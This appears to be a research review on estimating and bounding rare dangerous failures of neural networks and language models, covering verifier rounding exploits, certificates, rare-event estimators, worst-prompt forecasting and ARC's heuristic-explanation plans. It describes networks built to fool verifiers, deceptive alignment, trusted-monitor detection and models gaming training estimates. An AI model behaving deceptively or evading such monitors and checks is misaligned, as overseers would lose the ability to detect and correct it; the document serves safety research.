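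A subtler problem is that rounding can push a deployed network's output outside a verified bound. In single-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format cannot represent the exact sum. A network that starts with 100,000,000, adds 1 and then subtracts 100,000,000 therefore gets 0, but it gets 1 if it subtracts first. A verifier working in higher precision would correctly bound the exact answer at 1, while the deployed network could output 0.

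In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) exploited this gap. They built networks that detect the order and precision of their own arithmetic and change their behavior accordingly, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. Because the networks were designed to do this, the result does not show that rounding often invalidates proofs for ordinary networks, but it matters when someone may have tampered with a network.

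Verifiers usually guard against their own rounding errors with outward rounding, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up so that the bounds are guaranteed to contain the exact answer. To cover the deployed network as well, the bounds must also account for its rounding errors under every order of operations that its hardware might use. Szász and colleagues argue that such bounds are much harder to compute.

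The competition has also had to deal with rounding. Its earlier rules let counterexamples break the stated limits by a small amount, so a proof and a counterexample for the same problem could both count as correct. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the limits exactly. If the output misses the required condition by no more than 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points but does not count as evidence against another program's proof.

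Another response is to check each proof with a separate program. TorchLean, from George and colleagues, does this in Lean. It also guards against mismatches between the verified and deployed models, such as different rules for padding images or masking tokens in attention. Of 30 properties of handwritten-digit classifiers, the Lean checker confirmed none with IBP and six with CROWN, while an unchecked α-CROWN program reported verifying 13.

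Those 30 tests leave a gap in the checking because, for speed, they used the computer's built-in arithmetic, which Lean's proof-checking core cannot reason about. Running TorchLean's own model of rounding instead is slow. In an experiment with a neural controller, one stage took about 1,212 seconds with this model and 0.015 seconds in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library.

### What a certificate leaves unprotected

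A correct proof may also cover less than its users assume. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a robustness certificate guarantees only that the classification stays the same near a given input, not that it is right. If an attacker has already altered a picture of a cat so that the network classifies it as a dog, a verifier may certify "dog" for every nearby image. A classifier that always outputs "dog" would get a certificate for every image. Researchers avoid this problem in tests because they know the right labels, but users of a deployed system usually don't.

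The certificates also cover only a narrow range of changes. A certificate for changes of up to 2 steps per color value does not cover a 3-step change to a single value, which nobody would notice. Slightly rotating or shifting a picture can change many values by much more. These certificates don't address other threats, such as hidden behavior that an attacker inserts during training.

Cullen and colleagues go further and argue that certificates can reduce security. An attacker who can see them learns where not to search for harmful changes, so they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users. They also worry that the word "guarantee" will lead organizations to neglect other defenses. They accept that partial protection has value but expect false confidence to outweigh it. This expectation is a prediction, because they do not measure how users respond to certificates.

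### Proofs that use an understanding of the network

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proves lower bounds on a network's accuracy over all its possible inputs, whereas robustness certificates cover small regions around chosen inputs. The networks are small transformers with one attention layer, trained to output the largest of k numbers. With 64 possible numbers and k = 4, there are about 16.8 million inputs, so running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy. With k = 10, this would take more than 10^18 runs.

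A shorter proof has to use an explanation of how the network works. In these networks, attention gives most weight to the largest number, and the rest of the network copies that number to the output. A proof based on this mechanism can consider only the 262,144 combinations of three numbers and find the worst case for the others. For k = 4, this proved that accuracy was at least about 98%, and the true accuracy was above 99.9%. Even shorter proofs, which avoided checking every combination of three, gave a lower bound of about 83% at best.

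Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism. Among proofs of similar length, the bounds were tighter when the explanation matched the network more closely.

The main obstacle was the part of the network that the explanation left out. This part looked like noise and had little effect, but a proof has to bound that effect without checking every case. A short proof can bound each matrix separately and multiply the bounds. For four large random matrices that each at most double a vector's length, this gives a bound of 16. If the matrices are independent, the true maximum is only about 3.5, because a vector stretched most by one matrix is unlikely to point in the direction the next matrix stretches most. Multiplying the matrices first would give a tighter bound but make the proof longer. The excess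 grows with each additional matrix, so it is a serious problem for networks with many layers. Some researchers therefore prefer explanations that estimate such noise instead of bounding it.

### Moment propagation on trained networks

Moment propagation avoids this buildup of worst cases, but on trained networks it has mostly been tested for typical behavior. Kuang and Lin tested their covariance formulas on a trained network whose weights were random, to represent uncertainty about what the network had learned. They compared the predicted output distribution with one obtained by sampling, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The divergence was about a hundred times smaller than that of a leading earlier method that also avoids sampling. On real data, their method's uncertainty estimates were about as reliable as those of competing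 methods.

These results support using covariance propagation to estimate means, variances and ordinary error bars. They do not test the far tail, because even a jump of 20 standard deviations on one input in a billion would barely change the mean or the variance.

Small errors in the variance matter far more in the tail, even if the output is Gaussian. If a dangerous threshold appears to be six standard deviations above the mean, the estimated probability of crossing it is about one in a billion. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger than the estimate, the true probability is about 25 times higher. Wu and colleagues checked tail probabilities against sampling, but only on random networks.

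## Tests on language models

The usual benchmark for low probability estimation on language models comes from a study by Wu and Hilton, posted in 2024 and published in 2025. They used three small transformers with 1, 2 and 4 layers, trained on web text and Python code. For a given token, they asked how often the model ranks that token first among the 48,262 in its vocabulary when the input is random.

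The tests used eight input distributions, each of which draws an input's 21 to 34 tokens independently. One produces strings of hexadecimal characters, and another produces "He screamed:" or "She screamed:" followed by capital letters and punctuation. The model always outputs its top-scoring token, so only the input is random.

To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution. They then chose up to 256 tokens per case with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5, and gave each estimation method about 65,536 runs. With that many runs, plain sampling misses a one-in-100,000 event about half the time and a one-in-a-billion event almost always.

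### Searching for inputs that cause the event

Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a new distribution q that makes the event more common and then corrects for the change. If p is the original distribution, each input x that causes the event counts as p(x)/q(x) instead of 1.

Suppose a tester wants the probability that the first neuron in the small network, ReLU(x1 + x2), is at least 1.9. This probability is 0.00125, so plain sampling needs about 80,000 runs to estimate it to within 10%. The event requires both inputs to be at least 0.9, so the tester can sample each input from [0.9, 1] alone. The event then happens in half the runs, each occurrence is weighted by 0.0025, and 100 runs give the same precision.

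The new distribution has to cover every way the event can happen. If the tester draws both inputs from [0.95, 1], every run causes the event and counts as 0.000625. The estimate is then half the true probability, and because every run gives the same value, the tester can't detect the error from the data.

Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) makes helpful tokens more common at each position:

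new probability of a token ∝ old probability × exp(g/T)

Here g is the average gradient of the target token's score, which approximates how much placing this token at this position would raise that score. The temperature T controls the strength of the change. With T = 1, if one token's g is 2 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other's rises by a factor of about 7.4. The gradients depend on which inputs the program draws, so ITGIS updates g repeatedly. In each of 256 rounds, it draws 256 inputs, calculates an estimate and updates g. It then returns the average of the 256 estimates.

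ITGIS still chooses each token independently, which works poorly if, say, the target appears only when the last two tokens match. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) scores whole inputs instead:

new probability of an input ∝ old probability × exp(target's score/T)

Sampling directly from this distribution is hard, so MHIS takes a random walk through possible inputs. At each step, it picks a position in the input, uses the gradient to propose a new token, and accepts or rejects the change by a rule that ensures the walk visits inputs in proportion to their probability in the long run. It discards the first third of the walk, when these proportions have not yet settled.

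### Extrapolating from activations

Importance sampling returns zero if none of the inputs it samples cause the event. Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) can avoid this because it works with the model's final activation, the list of 512 numbers from which the model computes its token scores.

QLD records this activation for 65,536 random inputs and rescales the results so that every direction has variance 1 and no two directions are correlated. It then finds the shortest step from the average activation to one that would produce the target token, and splits each activation into a part a along that step's direction and a remainder b. Pairing every a with every b gives 4.3 billion synthetic activations, and QLD calculates the share that would produce the target. It sorts the a parts so that it doesn't have to check every pair.

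If a and b are independent Gaussians that contribute equally to the event, QLD needs only about 1/√p samples, or 32,000 for a one-in-a-billion event. If the event depends on a alone, QLD is no better than plain sampling.

The rescaling makes a and b uncorrelated, but not necessarily independent. Suppose each is 3 on 1% of inputs, -3 on another 1% and 0 otherwise, and they are never both nonzero. They are uncorrelated, and an event that requires a = b = 3 never happens, but QLD would estimate its probability at one in 10,000.

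The fourth method, a Gaussian fit, uses only the gap between the target's score and the highest score. It estimates the gap's mean and standard deviation from samples, then extrapolates to estimate the chance that the gap closes.

### How the four methods ranked

Squared error is a poor measure here, because an estimate of 0 would always look excellent. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends only on the ratio r of the true probability to the estimate:

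loss = r - ln r - 1

The loss is 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate and 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, which several methods often returned, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted formula that turned zeros into small positive numbers.

| Average loss | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant answer | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
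| Gaussian fit | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant takes the place of plain sampling, which would return zero for most of these tokens. Both importance-sampling methods beat QLD, and the Gaussian fit barely beat the constant. ITGIS got worse as the models got deeper, probably because its linear approximation became less accurate. The best loss, 1.4, is still modest, since overestimating every probability tenfold would give the same loss.

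Many more samples improved QLD only up to a point, and it still did worse than importance sampling. Its main problem was therefore the independence assumption, not too few samples.

Wu and Hilton are still interested in methods like QLD because finding a bad input can be much harder than estimating how common such inputs are. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody can feasibly find an input that gives a chosen hash. But treating the output as random gives a good estimate of how likely the chosen hash is.

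### A splitting method and a different ranking

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) reused the same models and true probabilities. They objected to the fitted adjustment because it relies on the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. They also corrected a bug in the public QLD code that had made QLD's results worse.

Without the adjustment, ITGIS and MHIS often returned zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided most zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu attribute the overestimates to QLD treating uncorrelated parts as independent.

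The paper's own method, GA-AMLS, uses splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Webb had applied splitting to the inputs of image classifiers, but GA-AMLS applies it to a language model's final activations. It starts with 2,000 activations and ranks them by how close the target token is to having the top score. It keeps the best 40%, copies them until there are 2,000 again, and moves each copy at random without letting it fall below the cutoff for that 40%. It then repeats this with a higher cutoff. Each round multiplies the estimated probability by 0.4, so about 23 rounds reach one in a billion.

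The random moves require a formula for how likely each activation is. GA-AMLS uses a bell-shaped distribution with heavier tails than a Gaussian and treats the rescaled directions as independent, which is a different independence assumption from QLD's. Some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any real input.

To compare the methods, Parulekar and Liu introduced a loss with an adjustable setting, α, for how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. At α = 1.5, an error by a factor of m in either direction costs about

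2(√m + 1/√m - 2)

At α = 2, the loss is almost the same as the Itakura–Saito loss. A small constant keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero.

The choice of α can reverse the ranking of two methods. Suppose one method overestimates every probability by a factor of a thousand, while another is exactly right on nine tokens out of ten and a thousand times too low on the tenth. Their average losses are about 59 and 6 at α = 1.5, so the second method ranks higher, but about 6 and 99 at α = 2, so the first does. Parulekar and Liu found the same kind of reversal between QLD and GA-AMLS.

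| Average loss | α | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA-AMLS | 1.5 | 17 | 51 | 28 |
| QLD | 1.5 | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| ITGIS | 1.5 | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| MHIS | 1.5 | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| GA-AMLS | 2 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,500 |
| QLD | 2 | 8 | 2,000 | 860 |
| ITGIS | 2 | 84,000 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
| MHIS | 2 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |

When overestimates and underestimates are penalized equally, GA-AMLS does clearly better than QLD on two models and about as well on the third. When underestimates are penalized more (α = 2), QLD does better on all three because its overestimates act as a safety margin. A developer could add a similar margin to GA-AMLS by multiplying its estimates by a fixed factor, so QLD's advantage here doesn't mean that its estimates contain more information about the model.

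The importance-sampling methods now rank last, mainly because of their estimates of zero. At α = 2, the penalty for estimating zero for a one-in-ten-million event is about 300,000, a figure that depends heavily on the small constant. Importance sampling's first place in the original study therefore depended partly on the adjustment and partly on the QLD bug.

None of these methods is precise. At α = 1.5, an error by a factor of about 110 on every token would give a loss of 17, although a few very large errors account for much of the average. Repeating a run doesn't reveal such errors. When Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS and QLD five times each on 264 tokens, differences between runs explained at most 1.2% of the variation in error, so five runs could give nearly the same answer even when it was far too low.

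For some inputs, the accuracy of GA-AMLS depends heavily on the assumed shape of the tail. In a small test on 12 tokens with hexadecimal inputs, 8% of its estimates were at least a thousand times too low. The share rose to 92% when a Gaussian replaced the heavier-tailed distribution.

The true probabilities of the rarest tokens are uncertain, since a one-in-a-billion event occurs only about four times in 2^32 runs. GA-AMLS still beat QLD at α = 1.5 on all three models among tokens that appeared 50 to 200 times, but QLD was clearly better on the two deeper models among tokens that appeared at least 2,000 times. GA-AMLS also takes much longer, with a median of 408 seconds per token on the 2-layer model, compared with 1.3 seconds for QLD.

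### Forecasting the worst prompt

Studies of larger models usually look at whole answers instead of single tokens. Jones and colleagues use a small test to forecast how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger deployment will be. They measure each test prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer to it shows the harmful behavior. These probabilities are useful even if the model never misbehaves during the test.

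Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that the highest risks follow a regular pattern. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to -log(-log p), plot the ten highest values against the logarithm of how rare they are, and extend a straight line through them. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a risk of at least 10^-6 and one in 1,000 has a risk of at least 10^-4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in rarity, one prompt in 10,000 will have a risk of at least 0.2%, and one in 100,000 a risk of at least 1.7%.

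They tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both models, using prompts that asked for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For most tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes a single run. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the converted values.

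The method can fail when a dangerous kind of prompt is too rare to appear in the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tried it on real user prompts marked as toxic, estimating the chance that a model's answer would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. A straight line through the highest risks of common prompts may contain no information about a different kind of prompt.

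Schwarzer and Niekum train the model so that its worst risks follow the forecast more closely. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold on new prompts, but the improvement on real toxic prompts was much smaller.

### Using a less safe version of the model

Other methods estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling on the answers. They add a vector to the model's activations that makes harmful answers more likely, sample from this altered model and reweight the results. Reweighting works only if the two models are similar enough, so the researchers can blend the models' token probabilities or switch back to the original model partway through an answer.

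On five open models, this method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples are enough to estimate probabilities of around 10^-4. But their reference estimates used 10,000 samples. At that rate, 10,000 samples would contain one harmful answer on average, so the comparison is a weak check for the rarest cases.

*Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, May 2026), published by the interpretability company Goodfire, extrapolates instead of reweighting. Pernice and Aranguri took Qwen 3 4B and a version with its ability to refuse largely removed, and mixed the two models' token scores in different proportions. This gave them a series of models between the safe original and the unsafe version. The logarithm of the rate of harmful answers fell roughly linearly as the safe model's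 share increased. If the rate is 10% when that share is 40% and 1% when it is 60%, the line predicts 0.01% for the safe model alone.

The factor of 30 in the title refers to sorting prompts, not to the accuracy of the estimated rates. Pernice and Aranguri took harmful requests that the model had refused 100 times in a row and tried to identify the ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. Their method needed up to 30 times fewer runs than plain sampling to sort the requests equally well. It also outperformed importance sampling, but the importance sampling in that comparison drew directly from the unsafe model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues use.

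A reader of the report pointed out that the two models may fail in different ways. Suppose the safe model uses one insult once in 100,000 answers and another once in a million, while the unsafe model uses only the second. Mixing in the unsafe model makes only the second insult more common, so the line would predict a failure rate of about one in a million, which leaves out most of the failures.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to write more secure code and then reversed the change in its token probabilities until insecure code became common. Their method needs labeled answers at only one point on the line, and it calculates the slope from how quickly the probability of each observed failure changes as the amplification increases.

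Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates measured by direct sampling, which were as low as a few in 100,000. On short expressions, where failures took only one form, tuned importance sampling was slightly more accurate but needed about four times as many labeled answers. On longer functions, importance sampling could be far off. In one case, none of the failing programs seen in direct sampling appeared among the amplified failures, and the reweighted estimate was 77 times too low, while the extrapolated estimate was 31% too high. Extrapolation's other errors included one estimate eight times too low and another five times too high. An auditor could not have known in advance which cases were unreliable, because checking for missing kinds of failure required the direct samples.

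### What access the methods need

Three more studies use ideas from rare-event sampling. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) adapts methods from statistical physics and computational chemistry. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model but devote more of their computation to partial answers whose activations suggest that a failure is likely. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates how often prompts cause a model to use excessive resources. Its method moves toward more extreme behavior in stages, much like splitting, and the paper tests it on ten open-weight models and two frontier models.

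| Method | Information used |
|---|---|
| ITGIS, MHIS | Gradients and token scores |
| QLD, GA-AMLS | Final activations |
| Gaussian fit | Token scores |
| Extreme-value forecast (Jones and colleagues) | Token probabilities or sampled answers |
| Steered importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Activations and token probabilities |
| Mixing two models (Pernice and Aranguri) | Token scores from both models |
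| ALE (Reichherzer and colleagues) | Token probabilities from both models |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu and colleagues) | Activations and sampled answers |
| Black-box tail estimates | Answers only |

None of the methods that use a model's internals propagates a distribution through its layers. QLD and GA-AMLS come closest, but they run the model on random inputs to collect activations and analyze only the final step from activations to tokens. Parulekar and Liu state that their estimates are not certified bounds, and none of the other methods in the table gives a sound bound on a failure rate either.

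BEAVER computes sound bounds for a fixed prompt, but its upper limits are far too high to show that a failure is rare. No published work appears to have proved a small upper limit on how often a deployed language model behaves dangerously across a realistic range of prompts, and nobody appears to have used cumulant propagation to estimate such a rate. The main test of cumulant propagation on rare events used random MLPs, which have no attention layers, and Gaussian inputs instead of text.

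## Arguments over which guarantee helps against rare dangerous behavior

Researchers have neither a small sound bound nor a reliable estimate for language models, so the choice between these goals depends largely on arguments about which one they can reach and how useful it would be. Supporters of "guaranteed safe AI" want proofs and sound bounds. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) would accept estimates, as long as they draw on enough knowledge of the network's structure.

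### The case for sound bounds

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose that safety-critical AI systems should come with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in that world model. They rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no guarantee, to level 10, a proof short enough for people to read and check. Standard tests are at level 2, and a sound upper limit on the probability of failure is at level 9. They argue that strong guarantees need level 8 or above.

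They first argue that testing is unreliable. Evaluators examined ChatGPT for months before its release, but users got around its safeguards within a day. The paper also notes that about a quarter of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that a deeper theory of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. But bridge engineers mostly rely on approximate models with generous safety margins, so this history supports theory in general more than it supports soundness.

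A better argument for soundness is that some errors do far more damage than others. If releasing a dangerous model does 10,000 times as much damage as holding back a safe one, holding back is the better choice whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about one in 10,000. A developer could allow for this by adding a safety margin to an estimate, but choosing the margin requires knowing how wrong the estimate can be.

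Selecting models by their estimated failure rates makes those estimates less trustworthy. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it a target. Suppose a developer trains 100 models that all fail once in a million runs, and each estimate is off by a random factor, typically about ten in either direction. The developer will pick the model with the lowest estimate, which will be roughly 300 times too low. If the developer instead picks the model with the lowest sound upper limit, that limit will still be correct.

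Errors with a common source are harder to notice, because averaging many estimates does not remove them. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a standard calculation from safety engineering: if two redundant components each fail at most once in n uses, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² uses. If one power cut can disable both components, every estimate of the joint failure rate that assumes independence will be too low.

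Other people can also check a proof without trusting its author or understanding the proof, because a program of a few hundred lines can do the checking. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this to help regulators, and countries that want to verify an agreement with a rival.

### Empty bounds and missing definitions

A sound bound can be too loose to be useful. BEAVER left an average of 22 percentage points unresolved for one language model, and that upper limit is too high to distinguish a model that fails once in ten runs from one that fails once in a billion.

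Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains the Python testing tool Hypothesis, doubts in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that verification will ever do what some of its supporters hope. He argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully, and that conclusions treating a computer's rounded numbers as exact are irrelevant to the real system. He somewhat overstates both points. Verifiers have proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and they can allow for rounding, though this loosens the bounds. But the properties proved for the classifier concerned small changes to given images, which are much simpler to deal with than whether a model's advice will hurt someone.

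Hatfield-Dodds's objection to world models is harder to answer. Even if a system is proven safe in a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality. One proposal would require proof that whatever a DNA synthesis machine makes is safe for humans. He replies that biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. He would rather researchers spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

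Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a guarantee can include doubt about the world model. If the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, then a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 - ε)^n. With an ε of one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety falls to 37% after a million steps. Keeping the total doubt below one in a billion over those million steps would require an ε below 10^-15, and it is hard to see how anyone could establish that for a model of human behavior.

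Proponents of world models also reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit so others can challenge them. This is a fair defense of writing world models, but by making it they concede that the final number is only as reliable as the assumptions.

Harm is also difficult to define. Whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the user's life, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer can substitute something easier to measure, but Dalrymple and colleagues warn that the substitute may stop corresponding to harm once a capable system optimizes for it. A proof about the substitute would still be valid, but it might not rule out harm.

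These problems are smaller when the property is narrow. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with machines that nobody can log into without the right credentials, or AI hardware with a remote off-switch. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that guarantees could cover only some parts of a system. One option is to turn some of what a model has learned into ordinary code that a verifier can check. It compares this to a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket, but not one that reproduces how they recognize their own mother.

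### Why a rough estimate might be enough

ARC also needs a definition of catastrophe, but the definition doesn't have to meet as high a standard. By default, ARC plans to detect catastrophes by having a weaker, trusted model examine each action of the stronger one. The trusted model would get more time, could question the stronger model and run experiments, and could flag anything it did not understand. If it caught only one catastrophe in a thousand, the measured rate would be a thousand times too low but still above zero.

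ARC's main argument concerns deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can cause harm later. ARC expects such a model to misjudge its situation occasionally and act harmfully during a test. A benign model would almost never do the same by accident, because catastrophic actions are complicated.

Even a very poor estimate can distinguish a benign model from a deceptive one if their failure rates differ enough. Suppose the benign model's failure rate is 10^-40 and the deceptive model's is 10^-12. Estimates that are wrong by a factor of ten billion in either direction would still be at most 10^-30 for the first and at least 10^-22 for the second. A sound upper bound of 10^-2 for both models would not distinguish them.

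Such an estimate must be accurate to within some number of factors of ten. The theorems of Wu and colleagues do not guarantee this, because they bound only the average absolute error over random weights.

The argument can also fail because of the detector. If some catastrophic actions have no chance of triggering it, a deceptive model that can identify those actions can look perfectly safe. Conversely, if harmless but confusing actions set off the detector once in a billion runs, they will hide a deceptive model that triggers it once in a trillion. ARC gives no measurement of the gap between benign and deceptive models.

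### Heuristic explanations

ARC wants to base its estimates on what it calls heuristic explanations. This means assuming by default that a system has no special structure, making a best guess on that basis, and revising the guess when someone points out structure. For example, treating the digits of π as random gives the estimate that one digit in ten is a zero. This appears to be right but is extremely difficult to prove.

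ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* explains why ARC prefers heuristic explanations to proofs for large networks. One reason is that bounding every small, unexplained interaction makes the result loose, which limited the compact proofs. Another is that it is notoriously hard to prove the absence of structure, for example in the digits of π. A heuristic explanation estimates the leftover interactions instead of bounding them. ARC tried this on a small transformer from the work on compact proofs, and the estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved lower bounds.

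ARC compares explanations by their total surprise, measured in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a coin flip. The total is the surprise in the explanation itself plus the surprise that remains once one has it. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that outputs TRUE for all 256 settings of its eight inputs. One half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, and the last gate joins the two halves with an OR, so the circuit computes "A or not A".

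| Structure noticed so far | Predicted rate of FALSE | Bits in explanation | Bits remaining | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 25% | 1 | 106.3 | 107.3 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 22% | 16 | 91.2 | 107.2 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 0% | 23 | 0 | 23 |

If FALSE were a catastrophe, the first three explanations would greatly overestimate the risk. In another circuit, missing structure could just as easily hide a risk. The totals are also a poor indicator that an important discovery is near. The pattern of NOT gates lowers the total by only 0.1 bits, although it is most of what is needed for the full answer.

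A heuristic explanation has no clear end point, unlike a proof, which is finished when a checker accepts it. ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimization that produced the behavior. If the two match, there is no reason to expect a better explanation. For a neural network, this comparison requires knowing how training shaped it.

### Twenty features that may share a cause

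For ARC's 20 features, each active on 1% of inputs, the probability of catastrophe is 10^-40 if they are independent and 10^-2 if they share one cause. Ordinary testing can tell these two cases apart, because a shared cause would produce about ten catastrophes in a thousand runs. The intermediate cases are harder, where the features usually activate independently but a rare cause activates them all at once.

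Suppose this happens on one input in a million. The true probability of catastrophe is then about 10^-6, which is 10^34 times the independent estimate. Any two features have a correlation of only about 0.0001 and are active together 1% more often than independence predicts. Groups of three are active together twice as often as predicted, and groups of four about a hundred times as often. The higher-order cumulants contain much clearer evidence, but a layer with 10,000 features has about 4 × 10^14 groups of four, far too many to track without knowing which ones to check.

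Sometimes the covariances contain no evidence that the features are dependent. Suppose that all 20 features are active on one input in 10,000, that exactly one feature, chosen at random for each input, is active on another 19.8% of inputs, and that none are active on the rest. Each feature is still active 1% of the time, and any two are active together with probability 0.0001, as if they were independent. A method that tracks only means and covariances therefore gives the same answer here as for 20 independent features, although the true probability that all 20 are active together is 10^-4 here and 10^-40 for independent features.

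Even a method with the right covariances can badly underestimate the probability of a rare event if its last step assumes a Gaussian. If all the features share one cause, the number of active features has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of about 2. A Gaussian with these values puts the probability of reaching 20 at about 10^-23, when the true probability is 10^-2.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does not propose to assume independence regardless of the model. In a later ARC example, an estimator multiplies three one-in-a-million probabilities only because an analysis of the model and its inputs has shown the events to be independent. A proof of independence would also give a sound bound. All 20 features are active together no more often than any five of them, so a proof that five are independent would limit the probability of catastrophe to 10^-10. This is below one in a billion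 and requires no knowledge of the other 15 features.

### The trouble with describing one layer at a time

Moment and cumulant propagation describe one layer at a time. ARC believes this approach is fundamentally flawed, partly because it discards information about how earlier layers computed a value, so it can treat two copies of the same calculation as unrelated. ARC concludes that an estimator has to model all the layers together.

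The other flaw is that an approximate distribution can give some probability to combinations of activations that no input can produce. For example, a network might calculate a value in two ways and compare the results, which always agree in a real run. If the approximate distribution gives some probability to a disagreement, and a disagreement leads to a catastrophic output, the estimated probability of catastrophe will be much too high. The neuron ReLU(y - 1) in the small network was a mild case.

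If a method allows only possible activations, its approximate distribution corresponds to some real distribution of inputs, and its estimate can be above zero only if those inputs include a catastrophic one. This is a problem because ARC wants estimates for cases where nobody can find such an input. ARC's example is a function on N inputs that is equally likely to be 0 everywhere or to be 1 on a single input, where no feasible calculation can determine which. A sensible estimate of the chance of a 1 on a random input is 1/(2N), but a method restricted to possible activations will generally have to give 0.

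ARC tentatively proposes keeping summary numbers such as moments without requiring that a distribution with those values exists. This would avoid the choice between the two problems, but it would also remove a simple check on an estimator's internal consistency.

### Training a model against the estimate

ARC wants to use its estimates to change models as well as to measure them. One program would search for input distributions on which the estimated probability of catastrophe is high, while training adjusted the model to lower that estimate. Ordinary adversarial training, by contrast, needs a specific input that causes the failure. Hilton describes a case in which an estimator finds three neurons that would cause a catastrophe if they were all active at once. Training could remove the danger even if nobody knew which inputs activate them.

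In the 20-feature example, if training halves the rate of every feature, the estimate that assumes independence falls by a factor of about a million, from 10^-40 to 10^-46. If the features share a cause, the true probability only falls from 1% to 0.5%. Training could even increase the risk. A change that makes each feature rarer but causes them all to occur together lowers the estimate and raises the true probability. This could happen even if the model isn't deceptive, because gradient descent moves toward whatever lowers the estimate.

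Training against a sound bound cannot create such a gap, because the true probability never exceeds the bound. MTL-IBP trained image classifiers with an unsound objective, but their guarantees still held because a verifier checked the finished networks. Language models have no comparable verifier for failures too rare to sample, so a developer would have to trust the same kind of estimate that training had just lowered.

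Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC in 2026 as its executive director, defends the plan in the discussion of his post *Returning to ARC*. He argues that a loss based on a model's mechanism could distinguish a good model from one that acts the same way in training but differently elsewhere, which a loss based on training behavior cannot do. When a commenter asked whether models would learn to game the explanation, Christiano answered that ARC would judge its methods by how they handle a model that is trying to get a low loss. That is the right test, but ARC does not yet have a method that passes it.

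### Doubts about the inputs

A former ARC researcher has argued that the plan is unlikely to work, partly because the probability of a failure depends on facts outside the model. Suppose a model fails only on prompts that are extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, all three at once, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the estimated probability of failure is 8 × 10^-12. But unkind prompts may well tend to be untrue too, and no analysis of the weights can reveal how strongly the two properties are correlated in the world.

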